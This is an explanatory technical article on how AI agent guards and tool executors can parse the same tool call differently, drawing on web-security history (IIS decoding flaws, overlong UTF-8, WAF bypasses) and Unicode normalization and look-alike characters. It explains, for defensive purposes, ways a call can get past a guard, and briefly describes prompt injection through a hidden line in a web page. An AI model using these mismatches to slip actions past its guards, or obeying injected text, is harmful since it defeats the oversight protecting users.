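# Input normalization failures in AI agent guardrails

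## How a guard and a tool come to read the same input differently

An AI agent is a language model that acts by calling tools, which are programs that read files, run commands, book rooms or query databases. The model writes a tool call, a request to run a named tool with given arguments. The request is usually in JSON, a text format that stores data as names paired with values. A separate program, the executor, carries out the request. Depending on the tool, the executor may be a shell (the program that runs typed commands), a file system interface or a server that offers tools over a network.

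Many agent systems place a guard in front of the executor because a bad call can delete the wrong file or cancel the wrong booking. A guard is any component that allows or blocks an input or an action, such as a rule matcher, a trained classifier, a policy engine or a person who clicks "approve". *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) describes a guard that decides on a proposed call using only what is available before execution: the user's request, the call itself, the policy, the visible state of the environment and the tool's schema, which declares the arguments the tool accepts. *Agentao* (2026) writes the guard as a mathematical function of the tool, its arguments, the current state and the policy, which returns allow, ask the user, or deny.

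In a running system, "the call" is a piece of text that each component interprets separately, though both definitions treat it as one fixed thing. An input normalization failure occurs when the guard and the executor interpret that text differently, so the guard approves one action and the executor performs a different, unapproved one.

### The path of a tool call

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize a planning document. The agent has a tool called `read_file`, which takes a `path` and, optionally, a `max_lines` that defaults to 100. The guard has one rule: the agent may read anything in the folder `docs`. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz (2026), in *Oops!... I Parsed It Again*, trace the components that such a call crosses, and on their account it would travel roughly like this:

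1. The model generates the arguments as text: `{"path": "docs/plan.txt"}`.
2. The provider, meaning the company or local server that runs the model, parses this text and builds a tool-call object from it. Some providers then hand over the raw argument text and others a parsed object. Where it is raw text, the arguments arrive as one JSON document packed inside a string of another, and later components have to unpack and parse it again.
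3. A gateway, if there is one, translates between the formats of different providers. It parses the arguments and writes them out afresh.
4. The client library and then the agent framework each parse the call once more. The framework finds the tool that the call names, and in many systems this is also where a validator compares the arguments with the schema.
5. The guard parses the arguments, finds a path inside `docs`, allows the call and writes its decision to a log.
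6. The executor decodes the arguments into its own data structure, perhaps fills in the missing `max_lines`, and passes the path to the operating system, which works out which file the path denotes.

At least five programs have parsed one short line of text by the time the file opens, possibly using five different libraries. They will all agree on `docs/plan.txt`. But JSON leaves some choices to whoever writes the parser, and most pairs of parsers that Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz compared disagreed on some inputs.

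A shell command goes through more steps after the framework releases it. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts five hops (points where one side writes the call out and the other parses it). The harness, which is the program that runs the agent, serializes the arguments, a wrapper passes them to an interpreter, the shell parses the command, the operating system hands the resulting words to a program, and the program parses those words as its own options and file names. Any of these hops can alter the call.

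Each component along this path tends to accept what the previous one sends. *Unvalidated Trust* (Schwarz, 2025) calls this trust inheritance and recommends that a system treat decoded or transformed content as untrusted until it has been reclassified. A guard's check therefore doesn't cover changes made to a call after the guard has read it, including well-intentioned ones.

### Parser differentials and canonical forms

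A British program reads the date 03/04/2027 as 3 April, and an American one reads it as 4 March. When two programs interpret the same bytes differently, the mismatch is called a parser differential. MITRE, a non-profit that maintains a public catalogue of software weaknesses, has a more general entry called *Interpretation Conflict*, for cases where one product handles inputs or steps differently from another and acts wrongly as a result.

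In *A Survey of Parser Differential Anti-Patterns*, Ali and Smith start with a simple formal model in which two parsers accept the same language but build different parse trees (the structures they assign to a text) for some valid input. They find that real cases do not fit this model well. In one of their examples, the input was invalid, but both parsers were too lenient and accepted a malformed character, then disagreed about where it ended. Requiring components to follow the standard therefore gives incomplete protection, because the standard may not specify what a lenient parser does with input that violates it.

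The classic remedy is canonicalization, which converts an input that can be written in several equivalent ways to a single agreed representation, its canonical form, before anything compares or checks it. In Ali and Smith's example, web browsers convert domain names to lower case, so that `Example.com` and `example.com` count as one site. MITRE's *Incorrect Behavior Order* covers products that validate an input before canonicalizing it, so that the check can't catch what the conversion reveals. *Faramesh* (2026) applies the idea to agents, where canonicalization should remove variation in how a proposed action is written but keep everything that matters for its execution.

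However, which details of an input matter depends on the program that executes it. Letter case matters in a password but not in a domain name. Converting input to a canonical form also does not ensure that two programs read it the same way. A guard can convert 03/04/2027 to 2027-04-03, check that date correctly against its rules, and then forward the original string to an American booking tool, which reads it as March 4. Ali and Smith list such differences in conversion to canonical form among the causes of parser differentials.

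### The safety condition

Write x for the input as it arrives, p_G(x) for the guard's reading of it, and p_T(x) for what the tool performs when it receives it. Let A be the set of actions that the policy allows. The guard protects the system only if, for every possible input x:

**if p_G(x) is in A, then p_T(x) is in A.**

If the policy permits only room bookings in April, the British guard reads an April date, which is in A, but the American tool books a room in March, which is not, so the condition fails on that input.

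This condition is one-way, and weaker than requiring the two readings to match. The guard and the tool may disagree about a comment field without any harm, because the disagreement never affects whether the action is in A. The guard may also mistake a harmless call for a forbidden one, which blocks legitimate work and annoys the user but does not violate the condition.

The term p_T(x) has to cover everything after the guard: each later hop, the shell, and the surroundings in which the command runs. *ParseGap* (Li, 2026) includes this in a formal definition, in which a command's effects depend on its text, the workspace, the files outside it, and the inherited environment. It also defines the "parse-then-shell gate", the architecture in which the condition is most exposed. Such a gate uses its own parser on a command, applies its rules to the result, and, on approval, sends the original string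 to a system shell, which parses it from scratch.

The same mismatch can occur when the language model, rather than a tool, receives the input. A filter or a person may check a document first, and the model can still receive different text from what they checked. *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (2026) studies this for Office files, where the page a person views can differ from the text an extraction program feeds to the model.

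The condition can fail even when no component is faulty. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz assume that the model, the guard and the executor all work as designed and that the guard enforces a correct policy on the call it reads. Testing either parser alone doesn't reveal the flaw, because it lies in the combination. The audit log doesn't reveal it either if it stores the guard's reading. A person who approves calls has the same limitation, because the approval prompt shows the call as one component parsed it.

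One of two ways to secure the condition is to make the readings identical, so that p_G(x) = p_T(x) for every x. *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory* (Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues, 2011) treats identical interpretation of messages as a basic requirement for building a secure system out of parts, and explains why it is so hard to meet. Separate implementations of one format drift into "mutually intelligible dialects", whose differences stay hidden until someone sends unusual input. Testing can expose a difference but cannot rule one out. A general procedure can decide whether two grammars describe the same set of strings if the languages are deterministic context-free, roughly those that a parser can read in one pass with a simple stack and no guessing. For more powerful grammars the question is undecidable. Many everyday formats need such grammars, including any in which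 a length field determines where another part ends. Even a proof that two parsers accept the same strings would not be enough, because they could still structure those strings differently.

*The Halting Problems of Network Stack* recommends avoiding such grammars wherever security relies on two parsers being equivalent. Simple formats are easier to check. *Certified Splitting* (2026) proves that for regular token sets, which are patterns a finite-state machine can recognize, a program can decide whether two readers ever split an input at different places, and can produce an example if they do.

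The other way is to let only one component read x. In this design, known as a shared parse, the guard parses the input and checks the result, and the executor runs that same result instead of the original text. Then p_T(x) is p_G(x) by construction, and the condition becomes "if the action is allowed, it is allowed", which is always true. For a restricted part of the Bash shell language, Li proves that such a gate starts only processes that belong to the plan it checked, apart from a fixed set of read-only probes, and passes no piece of the original string to a shell. The parse might still differ from what the model intended, in which case the agent does something useless or puzzling, but the guard will have checked that action.

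### Four failures that look alike

An agent that tidies a folder might have a guard that lets it delete drafts but not `notes.txt`. Something the user wanted to keep can be lost in four ways, and each needs a different fix.

The agent may ask to delete `Notes.txt`, with a capital letter. The guard treats capital and lowercase letters as different, finds no match with its rule and allows the call. The file system ignores case, as those on Windows and macOS do by default, and deletes the protected file. This is a misreading, and it is the only one of the four cases that is strictly a normalization failure. The rule was right and would have blocked the call if the guard had read the name as the file system does.

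An agent may ask to overwrite `notes.txt` with empty text. The guard reads the request correctly, but its rules cover deletion but not overwriting. Better parsing can't fix this kind of coverage gap. MITRE's *CWE-184* describes the most common form, an incomplete denylist (a list of what may not pass), and advises against relying on denylists alone.

A guard can read a request correctly and apply the right policy, yet still fail because something changes between the check and the use. Suppose the agent asks to delete `draft.txt` and the guard rightly allows it, but another program moves the notes to that name before the executor acts. GCVE's *Time-of-check Time-of-use (TOCTOU) Race Condition*, an entry in a public vulnerability database, gives the standard definition, in which a resource's state changes after the check in a way that invalidates the result. The action itself can also change.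 The first implementation in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) verified only a fingerprint of the agent's stated intent, so a different action could replace the approved one before execution. The fix was to check the exact bytes about to run. A later version still allowed an old approval to be reused, until the designers made each approval valid for a single use.

Finally, a web page that the agent reads may contain a hidden line telling it to empty the drafts folder. This is prompt injection, in which content the agent reads includes instructions written to change what it does. The model follows the instruction, the guard reads the call correctly, the rules permit deleting drafts, and the executor deletes them. The guard and the executor read the call the same way, so the fault lies in the model's decision. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security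 Research for AI Coding Agents*, separates what someone persuades a model to decide from what happens once the decision reaches the operating system. The system can mishandle a call even when the model has behaved well, and the execution layer can refuse a harmful call from a model that has been deceived. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) similarly puts the integrity of the model's judgment under its own heading, because an agent has to read untrusted material to do its work and no parser can remove that exposure.

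The border between a misreading and a coverage gap causes the most confusion in practice. One workable test is to apply the guard's rules to the input as the executor reads it. If the rules would then block the action, the guard misread the input. If they would still allow it, the rules have a gap. MITRE's catalogue sorts cases differently. Its entry on incomplete lists uses the example of a web filter that removes the word "script" only in lower case, which this test would class as a misreading because browsers ignore the case of that word. A note in the entry does acknowledge that interpretation errors can let in inputs that a list should exclude.

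Li separates the two more strictly, counting a parse divergence only when the gate and the shell disagree about a command's words or where it ends, and that disagreement led to the approval. An early prototype of Li's gate shows why the separation matters. The prototype left no second shell parse that could disagree with its own, but before it had rules for the arguments of individual programs, it still permitted 32 of 55 test commands whose effects broke the policy.

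Real incidents can combine these failures. For example, an injected instruction may well be how an awkward file name gets into a call.

### Where troublesome inputs come from

Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz distinguish three positions from which an adversary could supply an input that the guard and the executor read differently, and they warn that results for one position do not carry over to another.

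Someone who writes content that the agent reads, such as a web page or a shared document, has the least direct access to tool calls. Their text reaches a call only if the model copies it, and the model may rewrite, decode, shorten or refuse it. In tests, ten models kept irregular structure out of the call itself but often copied text faithfully into its arguments.

The operator of a tool server controls its schema. Many agents connect to third-party servers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for linking agents to tools, and a server's published schema determines which fields a validator accepts and which default values some components fill in. A guard and an executor can parse the same call identically but interpret it differently because they apply different schema declarations to it. The same party can both run a server and write content that the agent reads.

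A component between the provider and the agent, such as a gateway or proxy, can rewrite the call directly. Its effect depends on where it sits, because a framework that parses a call and writes it out again will often remove an oddity introduced earlier. The part of the path after the last framework that does this therefore matters most.

Mismatches also arise without an adversary. In the `read_file` example, the model left out `max_lines`, so a guard that does not fill in defaults would have checked a call with one argument while the executor ran a call with two. Such omissions are ordinary behaviour. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz tested six commercial models on a tool with an optional field, and five of them omitted the field in all 40 of their calls. The omission is harmless unless the default affects whether the policy allows the action.

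The best evidence of how often this happens in daily work comes from shell commands. *QuoteBench* (2026) examines failures of quoting, the marks that tell a shell which characters to take literally. It holds the model's output fixed and changes a single parser, which traces to the command path damage that one might otherwise blame on the model. Yang and colleagues studied production records of 47,828 shell calls that six developers' agents made on Windows machines over 11 weeks. Because different texts can denote the same action, they compared how the receiving program parsed each call to decide whether it had changed on the way. A plain string comparison wrongly flagged 15 of 35 unchanged pairs.

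The Bash tool of Claude Code, a widely used coding agent, altered 12.0% of the calls that carried code, escape sequences or long text. It left all other Bash calls unchanged, so the share of all Bash calls altered is smaller, and the figure covers only one tool on one operating system. But Yang and colleagues measured ten harnesses, and each altered at least one call. The changes are mundane, such as missing quotation marks, a long argument cut short, or one argument split in two.

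A guard that sits before such a hop approves the text as the model wrote it, but the shell receives different text. When the path altered backslashes, the wrong action ran without any reported error in 80.7% of cases. When a call did fail, the usual diagnosis, based on the record of what the agent sent and received, attributed 95.1% of the failures to the model, though the path had caused more than half of them.

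## What web security learned about canonicalization

Standard advice in web security is to decode an input completely before checking it. Much of the history behind that advice involves Microsoft's web server, Internet Information Server (IIS). Microsoft fixed three canonicalization flaws in it between August 2000 and May 2001.

### Three flaws in one web server

A web server publishes the files in certain folders and should refuse requests for anything else. Visitors request files by web address, and many addresses can refer to the same file, so the server has to work out which file is being requested before deciding whether to send it.

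Microsoft's *Patch Available for 'File Permission Canonicalization' Vulnerability* (2000) describes an error in how IIS converted addresses into file locations. When an address was malformed in a particular way, IIS found the correct file but treated it as if it were in a folder higher up the same branch, and applied that folder's permissions. If a script's own folder only let visitors run it, and the higher folder also let them read files, a visitor could read the script's source code. The flaw affected only some file types and some server layouts.

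A much worse flaw followed in October. Microsoft's *Patch Available for 'Web Server Folder Traversal' Vulnerability* (2000) reports that another kind of malformed address gave access to any file on the drive that held the web folders, including the operating system's own programs. *Microsoft IIS 4.0 / 5.0 vulnerable to directory traversal via extended unicode* (2000), a note from CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates vulnerability reports, explains that IIS refused a plain request that climbed out of the web folders but accepted the same request when it was encoded with certain Unicode characters. The August patch turned out to fix this flaw too, although Microsoft described the two as completely different. It made IIS treat the malformed address as invalid.

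GIAC, which certifies security professionals, attributes the October flaw to IIS decoding Unicode characters after it had checked the path. Florian Weimer, whom Bailiff (2000) quoted on the security mailing list Bugtraq that month, partly blamed the decoder, which accepted byte sequences that were already invalid under the standard at the time.

In the flaw that Microsoft's *Superfluous Decoding Operation Could Allow Command Execution via IIS* (2001) describes, the server began in the right order and then undid the benefit:

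1. IIS decoded the request to put it in canonical form.
2. It applied its security checks to the decoded request.
3. It decoded the result again.
4. It acted on whatever came out.

In a web address, a percent sign followed by two hexadecimal digits stands for one character, and `%20` stands for a space. CERT/CC's *IIS decodes filenames superfluously after applying security checks* (2001) gives the example `A%20Filename%20With%20Spaces`, which a server decodes to `A Filename With Spaces`. Decoding that name a second time changes nothing, so the extra decoding is harmless on ordinary requests and easy to overlook. But suppose a visitor requests a file whose actual name contains a percent sign, such as `sale%20list.txt`. The first decoding of a correctly written request yields that name, which passes the security check. The second decoding then turns `%20` into a space, and the server opens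 `sale list.txt`, a different file that it hasn't checked.

In the notation of the safety condition, with d for decoding, the guard's reading p_G(x) was d(x) and the executor's reading p_T(x) was d(d(x)). The two agree only when a second decoding leaves d(x) unchanged. A check made before the last decoding may examine a different string from the one the program uses. Such a check is reliable only if the remaining steps cannot turn an allowed string into a forbidden one, and a decoder that can produce any character does not guarantee this.

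Microsoft noted that the October flaw did not bypass file permissions, which the operating system applies to the file it opens, after all decoding. By default, those permissions let anonymous visitors run most system commands, so they gave many servers little protection. Administrators who had tightened them, or who kept the web folders on a separate drive, faced much less risk.

### One character, one encoding

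The lax decoder that Weimer complained of had broken a rule of UTF-8, the most common way of storing Unicode text as bytes. Unicode gives every character a number, and UTF-8 writes that number in one to four bytes, depending on its size. Yergeau (2003), in *UTF-8, a transformation format of ISO 10646*, the standard also known as RFC 3629, defines the lengths as follows:

| Bytes | Bits available for the number | Character numbers |
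|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 0 to 127 |
| 2 | 11 | 128 to 2,047 |
| 3 | 16 | 2,048 to 65,535 |
| 4 | 21 | 65,536 to 1,114,111 |

The letter A has the number 65, which fits in one byte. A program could also pad the number with zeros and spread it over two bytes, like writing 65 as 00065. This is called an overlong encoding, and the standard forbids it. Each row of the table covers a separate range of numbers, so each character has exactly one valid encoding.

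The rule protects programs that inspect text without decoding it. Many filters search the raw bytes for a character with a special meaning, such as the slash that separates folders. That search is reliable only if every slash appears as the same single byte. If a later decoder accepts an overlong encoding of the slash, the filter misses it and the decoder still produces a slash. Yergeau reports that a widespread virus used this weakness against web servers in 2001.

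The previous version of the standard, which Weimer quoted, only warned about decoding invalid sequences. Yergeau turned the warning into a binding requirement on every decoder. A correction to the Unicode standard also forbids programs from interpreting the longer forms, according to SEI, the software engineering institute that publishes the CERT coding rules.

Even so, SEI points out that decoders handle invalid sequences differently, and only some may insert a replacement character. A guard and an executor that both treat an overlong slash as invalid can still produce different strings, unless one of them rejects the whole input. The UTF-8 standard also covers only how bytes become characters. Unicode normalization addresses other differences, such as whether an accented "é" is one character or a plain "e" followed by a separate accent.

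### The weakness classes

MITRE's catalogue of software weaknesses has separate entries for these errors. *CWE-180* covers validating input before canonicalizing it. Its example is a short program that accepts any path beginning with `/safe_dir/` and then converts the path to canonical form. A path can begin that way and then move up to the parent folder, so it passes the check but leads outside the permitted folder. The fix is to convert the path first and then check the result.

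The broader entry, MITRE's *CWE-179*, covers any check that runs before a step that modifies the input, even a step meant to make it safer. Suppose a publishing system refuses titles that contain `draft`, and a later routine deletes hyphens. The title `dra-ft` passes the check and comes out as `draft`. MITRE expects such errors to become more common as secure programming spreads, because they usually come from badly implemented defences. Most reports concern file paths, but MITRE notes that the concept applies wherever validation occurs.

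Both of those entries describe a mistake inside one product, which its developer can fix by moving a line of code. MITRE's *CWE-436* (2006) covers interpretation conflicts between two products. These conflicts typically arise in proxies, firewalls and anti-virus software, which rely on assumptions about how another program will behave. Putting the steps in the right order does not fix such a conflict, as the British guard and the American booking tool showed.

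### A guard that has to predict the receiver

The first example in MITRE's conflict entry is a paper older than any of the Microsoft flaws. *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service* (Ptacek and Newsham, 1998) examines intrusion detection systems, which copy traffic off a network and search it for signs of attack. Because the monitor is usually a different machine from the ones it protects, it has to predict what a receiving computer will do with each packet. Ptacek and Newsham argued that the packet does not contain enough information to predict this.

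Some of the facts the monitor lacks are fixed properties of the receiver. For example, each packet carries a checksum, a number used to detect damage in transit, and some operating systems drop packets with a wrong checksum while others accept them. An administrator could in principle configure the monitor with the operating system each machine runs. Other facts change from moment to moment. A computer that has run out of memory discards packets it would normally accept, and the monitor cannot detect this from the traffic.

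Ptacek and Newsham used "insertion" for cases where the monitor accepts data that the receiver rejects, and "evasion" for cases where a discrepancy lets data get past the monitor. They tested four of the most popular commercial products and found each one vulnerable to every class of attack they tried. They also objected that a passive monitor fails open, so traffic continues if the monitor crashes. A good firewall fails closed and cuts the connection. An agent guard that sits between the model and the executor can be built to fail open or closed.

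The same conflict later arose in web traffic between two programs that both take part in the exchange. Requests often pass through a proxy on their way to the site's server. HTTP, the protocol of the web, has more than one way to mark where a request ends. *HTTP Request Synchronization Defeats Discrepancy Attacks* (2025) explains request smuggling, in which the proxy uses one marker and the server uses another. The two programs then divide the same bytes into different requests, so the server can receive a request that a firewall on the proxy never examined as a separate request.

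Researchers look for such conflicts with differential testing, which gives the same input to two or more implementations and compares the results. The method doesn't require agreement on the correct result, so it helps when a format has no specification or has competing ones. *PickleFuzzer* (2026) gives the example of web addresses, which two standards bodies define differently. Parsers often try to satisfy both definitions or follow obsolete ones. Kallus and Smith tested Python's address parsers this way and found several previously unknown bugs.

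### Ambiguous languages

Language-theoretic security, or LangSec, was founded by Sassaman and colleagues and treats every input format as a formal language and the code that accepts input as a recognizer for that language. *CBCL* (2026), which proposes a communication protocol for agents, summarizes LangSec's central observation that exploitable errors become more likely when a language is more complex than the kind of recognizer a parser implements. Input that violates the designers' assumptions can then make the program perform computations nobody planned, which LangSec writers call "weird machines". In an early demonstration, Kaminsky, Patterson and Sassaman used parser differentials against X.509, the certificate format websites use to prove their identity.

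Ambiguity is the hardest case for a guard, because two components can interpret an input differently even when both parse it correctly. In the instruction "delete drafts and notes older than a month", the age limit may apply to both kinds of file or only to the notes. If the guard takes the first reading and the executor takes the second, the guard approves deleting some old files and the executor deletes every draft.

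A cautious guard could approve an input x only when every legal reading of it is allowed, that is, when the set of readings R(x) is a subset of A. This satisfies the safety condition as long as R(x) always includes the executor's reading. The test is easy to apply to the instruction about drafts, which has two readings to check. But an input can have a great many readings, and no general procedure can decide whether a context-free grammar, the usual notation for programming languages, is ambiguous. Lenient executors also accept readings outside the grammar. A guard for such a language will either miss some cases or refuse a lot of legitimate input. The LangSec remedy is therefore to change the language so that each valid input has a single reading that a simple parser can find.

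### Parsing discrepancies in web application firewalls

*WAFFLED* (Akhavani, Jabiyev and colleagues, 2025) provides the best measurement of how far commercial guards fall short of this. It tests web application firewalls, which closely resemble agent guards because they inspect each request on its way to a web application and block those that match their rules.

The experiment separated bypasses caused by misreading from those caused by weak rules. Each test request contained a plain, well-known attack text that the firewalls' standard rules block. A program then altered the structure around that text, such as headers and separators, but not the text itself. Small applications built on seven popular web frameworks ran behind the firewalls and recorded what they could parse. A request counted as a bypass only if the firewall let it through and the framework recovered the attack text intact.

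The second requirement mattered a great deal because most of the firewalls in effect failed open, letting through malformed requests that they could not parse. If every request that got past a firewall had counted as a success, more than half of the altered requests could have qualified, even though frameworks frequently reject malformed requests.

From 373,670 requests, Akhavani and colleagues extracted 1,207 unique bypasses:

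| Format of the request | Unique bypasses |
|---|---|
| JSON | 557 |
| Multipart forms, used for file uploads | 351 |
| XML | 299 |

Every framework received at least one request that bypassed a firewall. The firewalls of Cloudflare, Google and Microsoft all let some of these requests through, as did the open-source ModSecurity. The abstract also names Amazon's firewall, but the detailed results list no bypass for it.

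The total counts distinct minimal alterations for each pair of firewall and framework, under default settings in 2024, so it is not a failure rate. A longer search would probably have found more. All four affected vendors acknowledged the reports, and some were already working on fixes or moving to newer rules. The most relevant finding for agents is that the firewalls stopped the attack text when they parsed the request correctly, so better rules would not have helped. Amazon's result suggests that a firewall can avoid these discrepancies, at least the ones this search could find.

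Akhavani and colleagues also built a tool to repair multipart forms. It parses each form with a strict parser generated from the standard's grammar and stores the result in a data structure that cannot represent deprecated or optional features. It then writes a new form from that structure and forwards it in place of the original. If parsing fails, it rejects the request. Out of 63 requests sampled from the known bypasses, the tool rejected 55 and rewrote 8, and Cloudflare's firewall then blocked all 8. The tool also accepted the valid forms from three projects' test suites. These results are good evidence for the principle of strictly parsing and rewriting input, but much weaker evidence for the tool itself, which nobody attacked directly. It also handles only one format and was not designed for production speed.

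Akhavani and colleagues also tested which request formats sites accept. They collected 100 password-reset pages, excluded about half for practical reasons, and resent the ordinary form requests from the rest in multipart format. More than 90% of the tested sites accepted both formats. The sample is small, but it suggests that many applications accept formats their owners never chose to support, and the firewall has to parse each one correctly.

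Longer chains of components create more chances for a mismatch. *Lost In Translation*, a talk by Barnett and Barnett at the 2025 Black Hat USA conference, compares a request's journey to the game of telephone, in which the message changes slightly with each player. It sorts Unicode mismatches into decoding errors, truncation, look-alike characters, letter case and combining accents, but reports no measurements. It recommends normalizing before any security logic, validating how each component decodes web addresses, and confirming which normalization forms are in use.

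### Current practice

Written guidance now agrees that canonicalization should come before validation. MITRE advises developers to decode and canonicalize input to the application's internal representation before validating it, and never to decode the same input twice. OpenSSF's *CWE-180*, a page in the Open Source Security Foundation's coding guide, gives the same order. MITRE classifies the mistake of validating before canonicalizing under unvalidated input, the first category in the 2004 list of top risks from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes web security standards.

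"Decode once" is harder to follow than it sounds, because each component may decode the input independently. A developer who adds a decoding step to a guard has to know whether the web server in front of it has already decoded the input and whether the library behind it will decode it again. In the double-decoding flaw, the checks would have been in the right place if the server had decoded only once.

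Rejecting a malformed input is usually safer than repairing it. A repair modifies the input, and the hyphen example shows how a modification can create what the check was meant to detect. The guard must also infer what the sender meant, and the receiver may interpret the input differently. Microsoft's patch for the October 2000 flaw rejected the malformed address. Rewriting can still be safe if, as with the multipart tool, the firewall checks the rewritten text and the application receives that same text.

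Validation also can't account for every place a value will end up. The surname O'Brien is valid, but its apostrophe can end a piece of quoted text in a database command. The usual solution is output encoding, in which the program converts the value to the notation of whatever system will read it next, just before passing it on. A database then treats the apostrophe as part of the name, and a browser displays an angle bracket instead of treating it as the start of an HTML tag.

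### What carries over to agents

Nearly all of this applies to the tool side of an agent. JSON, shell commands and file paths have grammars, so a developer can find the last decoding step and put the check after it. Agent failures already fit existing weakness classes. A public database lists 289 vulnerabilities under MITRE's interpretation-conflict class, including October 2026 flaws in the command-approval checks of two coding agents.

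Strict rejection should be less disruptive for agents than for websites. Akhavani and colleagues acknowledge that firewall vendors have to weigh strictness against compatibility with their customers' applications, but a model that receives an error message can often rewrite the call in the required form.

*CBCL* cites von Hippel and Miyazono's argument that AI security is fundamentally a LangSec problem, with structured output and tool use as key points of attack. Those parts of an agent have a formal language, but a language model has no fixed grammar for the text it reads. A guard therefore has no parser to share with the model, and no canonical form covers all the text that the model would understand in the same way. The model can often understand misspelled, translated or encoded text without a separate decoding step after which a developer could place a check.

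A guard that checks text before a model reads it has roughly the same problem as Ptacek and Newsham's monitor, because it must predict the behaviour of a receiver that the input alone does not determine. The model may respond differently to the same text on another run. It can also decode a passage halfway through a task, or call a tool that does, so nobody can know in advance how many times the text will be decoded. Schwarz's recommendation to treat decoded content as untrusted until the system has classified it again fits this situation better than a single check when the input arrives.

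The LangSec remedy of shrinking the language a program accepts does transfer to agents. *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (2025) applies it to messages between an assistant and outside agents. One language model converts each free-text message into named fields with restricted values, and an ordinary program checks the result before the assistant receives it, rejecting any field outside a closed list. Another model builds that list from examples of harmless conversations, since writing one by hand for every domain would be tedious and could miss legitimate requests.

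An outsider may still deceive the converting model, but the verifier does not depend on that model's judgment. The verifier guarantees only the form of a value, so a deceived converter can still choose a permitted value that is wrong, such as a valid date on which the user is busy. The approach suits tasks like booking a trip, which fits into a few dozen fields, better than tasks like editing someone's essay, for which the agent needs the essay itself.

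## Equivalent, look-alike and invisible characters

A strict UTF-8 decoder turns any valid byte sequence into exactly one character sequence, but people and programs can still write the same word with different characters. The letter "é" has two spellings, a Cyrillic letter can replace the Latin letter it resembles, and some characters take up no space on the screen. A guard that compares text character by character treats all these variants as different strings, but the tool, model or person that receives the text may treat some of them as the same.

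### Code points and normalization forms

Unicode assigns each character a number called a code point, usually written in hexadecimal after "U+". The Latin "a", for example, is U+0061. Version 18.0 of the standard contains 172,808 characters, according to the Unicode Consortium's September 2026 announcement. Programs normally compare strings by their code points, regardless of how the strings look on a screen.

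The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (UAX #15, 2026) defines two kinds of equivalence. Canonically equivalent sequences represent the same abstract character and should always look and behave alike, as the two spellings of "é" do. Compatibility equivalence is weaker and covers variants that may look or behave differently, such as the ordinary "A" and the full-width "Ａ", which is as wide as a Chinese character.

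Unicode normalization converts a string to a standard form in two or three steps:

1. Split every composite character into its parts, and keep splitting until nothing more comes apart. The forms with a K in their name also replace compatibility variants at this point.
2. Put combining marks, such as accents that attach to the letter before them, into a fixed order.
3. For the two forms ending in C, join letters and marks again wherever Unicode has a suitable composite character.

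The C stands for composition, the D for decomposition and the K for compatibility. The four forms treat three familiar cases as follows:

| Form | "é", written either way | The ligature "ﬁ" | Full-width "Ａ" |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFD | "e" and a separate accent | unchanged | unchanged |
| NFC | one character | unchanged | unchanged |
| NFKD | "e" and a separate accent | "f" and "i" | "A" |
| NFKC | one character | "f" and "i" | "A" |

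Two strings are equivalent if their normalized versions match exactly. None of the Unicode normalization forms changes ASCII, the 128 basic characters that make up most commands and program code. Other text can change even under NFC, the mildest form for ordinary text. For example, NFC turns the ohm sign into the Greek letter omega.

NFKC lets a guard's rule about the word "office" match text in which a typesetting program has merged "ffi" into one character, but it can also change the text's meaning. It turns a raised 5 into an ordinary 5, so 2⁵, which equals 32, becomes 25. If a guard with a limit of 30 checks the normalized text and a calculator receives the original, the guard approves 25 and the calculator uses 32. The Unicode Consortium warns that NFKC and NFKD "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text" and compares them to converting text to capitals, which helps with matching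 but loses information.

Joining two normalized strings can produce an unnormalized one, for example if the first ends in "a" and the second begins with a combining accent. A program that assembles a command or message from parts should therefore normalize the finished string.

Different software versions can also cause a mismatch. Since Unicode 4.1, a character's normalized form has stayed the same in every version that includes the character, but an older library leaves newer characters unchanged. *No Tokenizer, Still a Gap* (Nemecek, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used a Python library with Unicode 14.0 data, and 158 of the study's 8,275 substitute characters were too new for it. A guard and a tool could both apply NFKC and still normalize such a character differently.

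### Look-alikes and skeletons

The Cyrillic "а" (U+0430) looks identical to the Latin "a" in most fonts. Unicode calls such characters confusables. These two letters belong to different alphabets and neither is a variant of the other, so none of the four Unicode normalization forms merges them. Merging them would damage ordinary Russian text by replacing some of its letters with Latin ones.

Nemecek and colleagues studied watermarks, hidden signals that a program can write into text by swapping in look-alike characters. Across 40 language varieties, NFKC removed 96% of the compatibility variants but left 93% of the look-alikes from other scripts.

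A separate standard, UTS #39, provides a way to detect them. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2025) is its 2025 edition. It comes with a data file that assigns each confusable character a prototype, the character or characters that represent everything similar in appearance. The developer paultendo, in *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*, puts the number of mapped characters at about 6,565. To compare two strings, a program computes a "skeleton" of each:

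1. Convert the string to NFD.
2. Delete characters that normally have no visible effect of their own.
3. Replace every remaining character with its prototype.
4. Convert the result to NFD again, because the prototypes may have introduced composite characters.

Two strings are confusable if they have the same skeleton, which is the string left after replacing certain characters with standard look-alikes. The Cyrillic "а" becomes a Latin "a", the digit 1 becomes a lowercase "l", and "m" becomes "rn", so "modem" and "modern" share the skeleton "rnodern".

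As that example shows, a skeleton is useful for comparison but a poor replacement for the original text. The Unicode Consortium states in the 2026 edition that the mappings "should definitely not be used as a 'normalization' of identifiers", strings that name a particular thing, such as an account or a website. It compares skeletons to hash codes, which a program computes and compares but never displays. Skeletons can change between Unicode versions, so a system that stores them has to recompute them after an upgrade.

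The data is too broad in some places and too narrow in others. If one character resembles a second and the second resembles a third, the file groups all three, even where the first and third are easy to tell apart. Some pairs look alike only in certain fonts. The file also misses some different sequences that look identical, such as two spellings of the Tamil word "shri". Some developers edit the file. One team, described in paultendo's *confusable detection without nfkc*, dropped the mapping from "m" to "rn" to avoid false matches.

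A skeleton is useful only when compared with other skeletons. An agent's guard could compute one for every name in the user's address book and pause when a new recipient's name has the same skeleton as an existing contact's but different code points.

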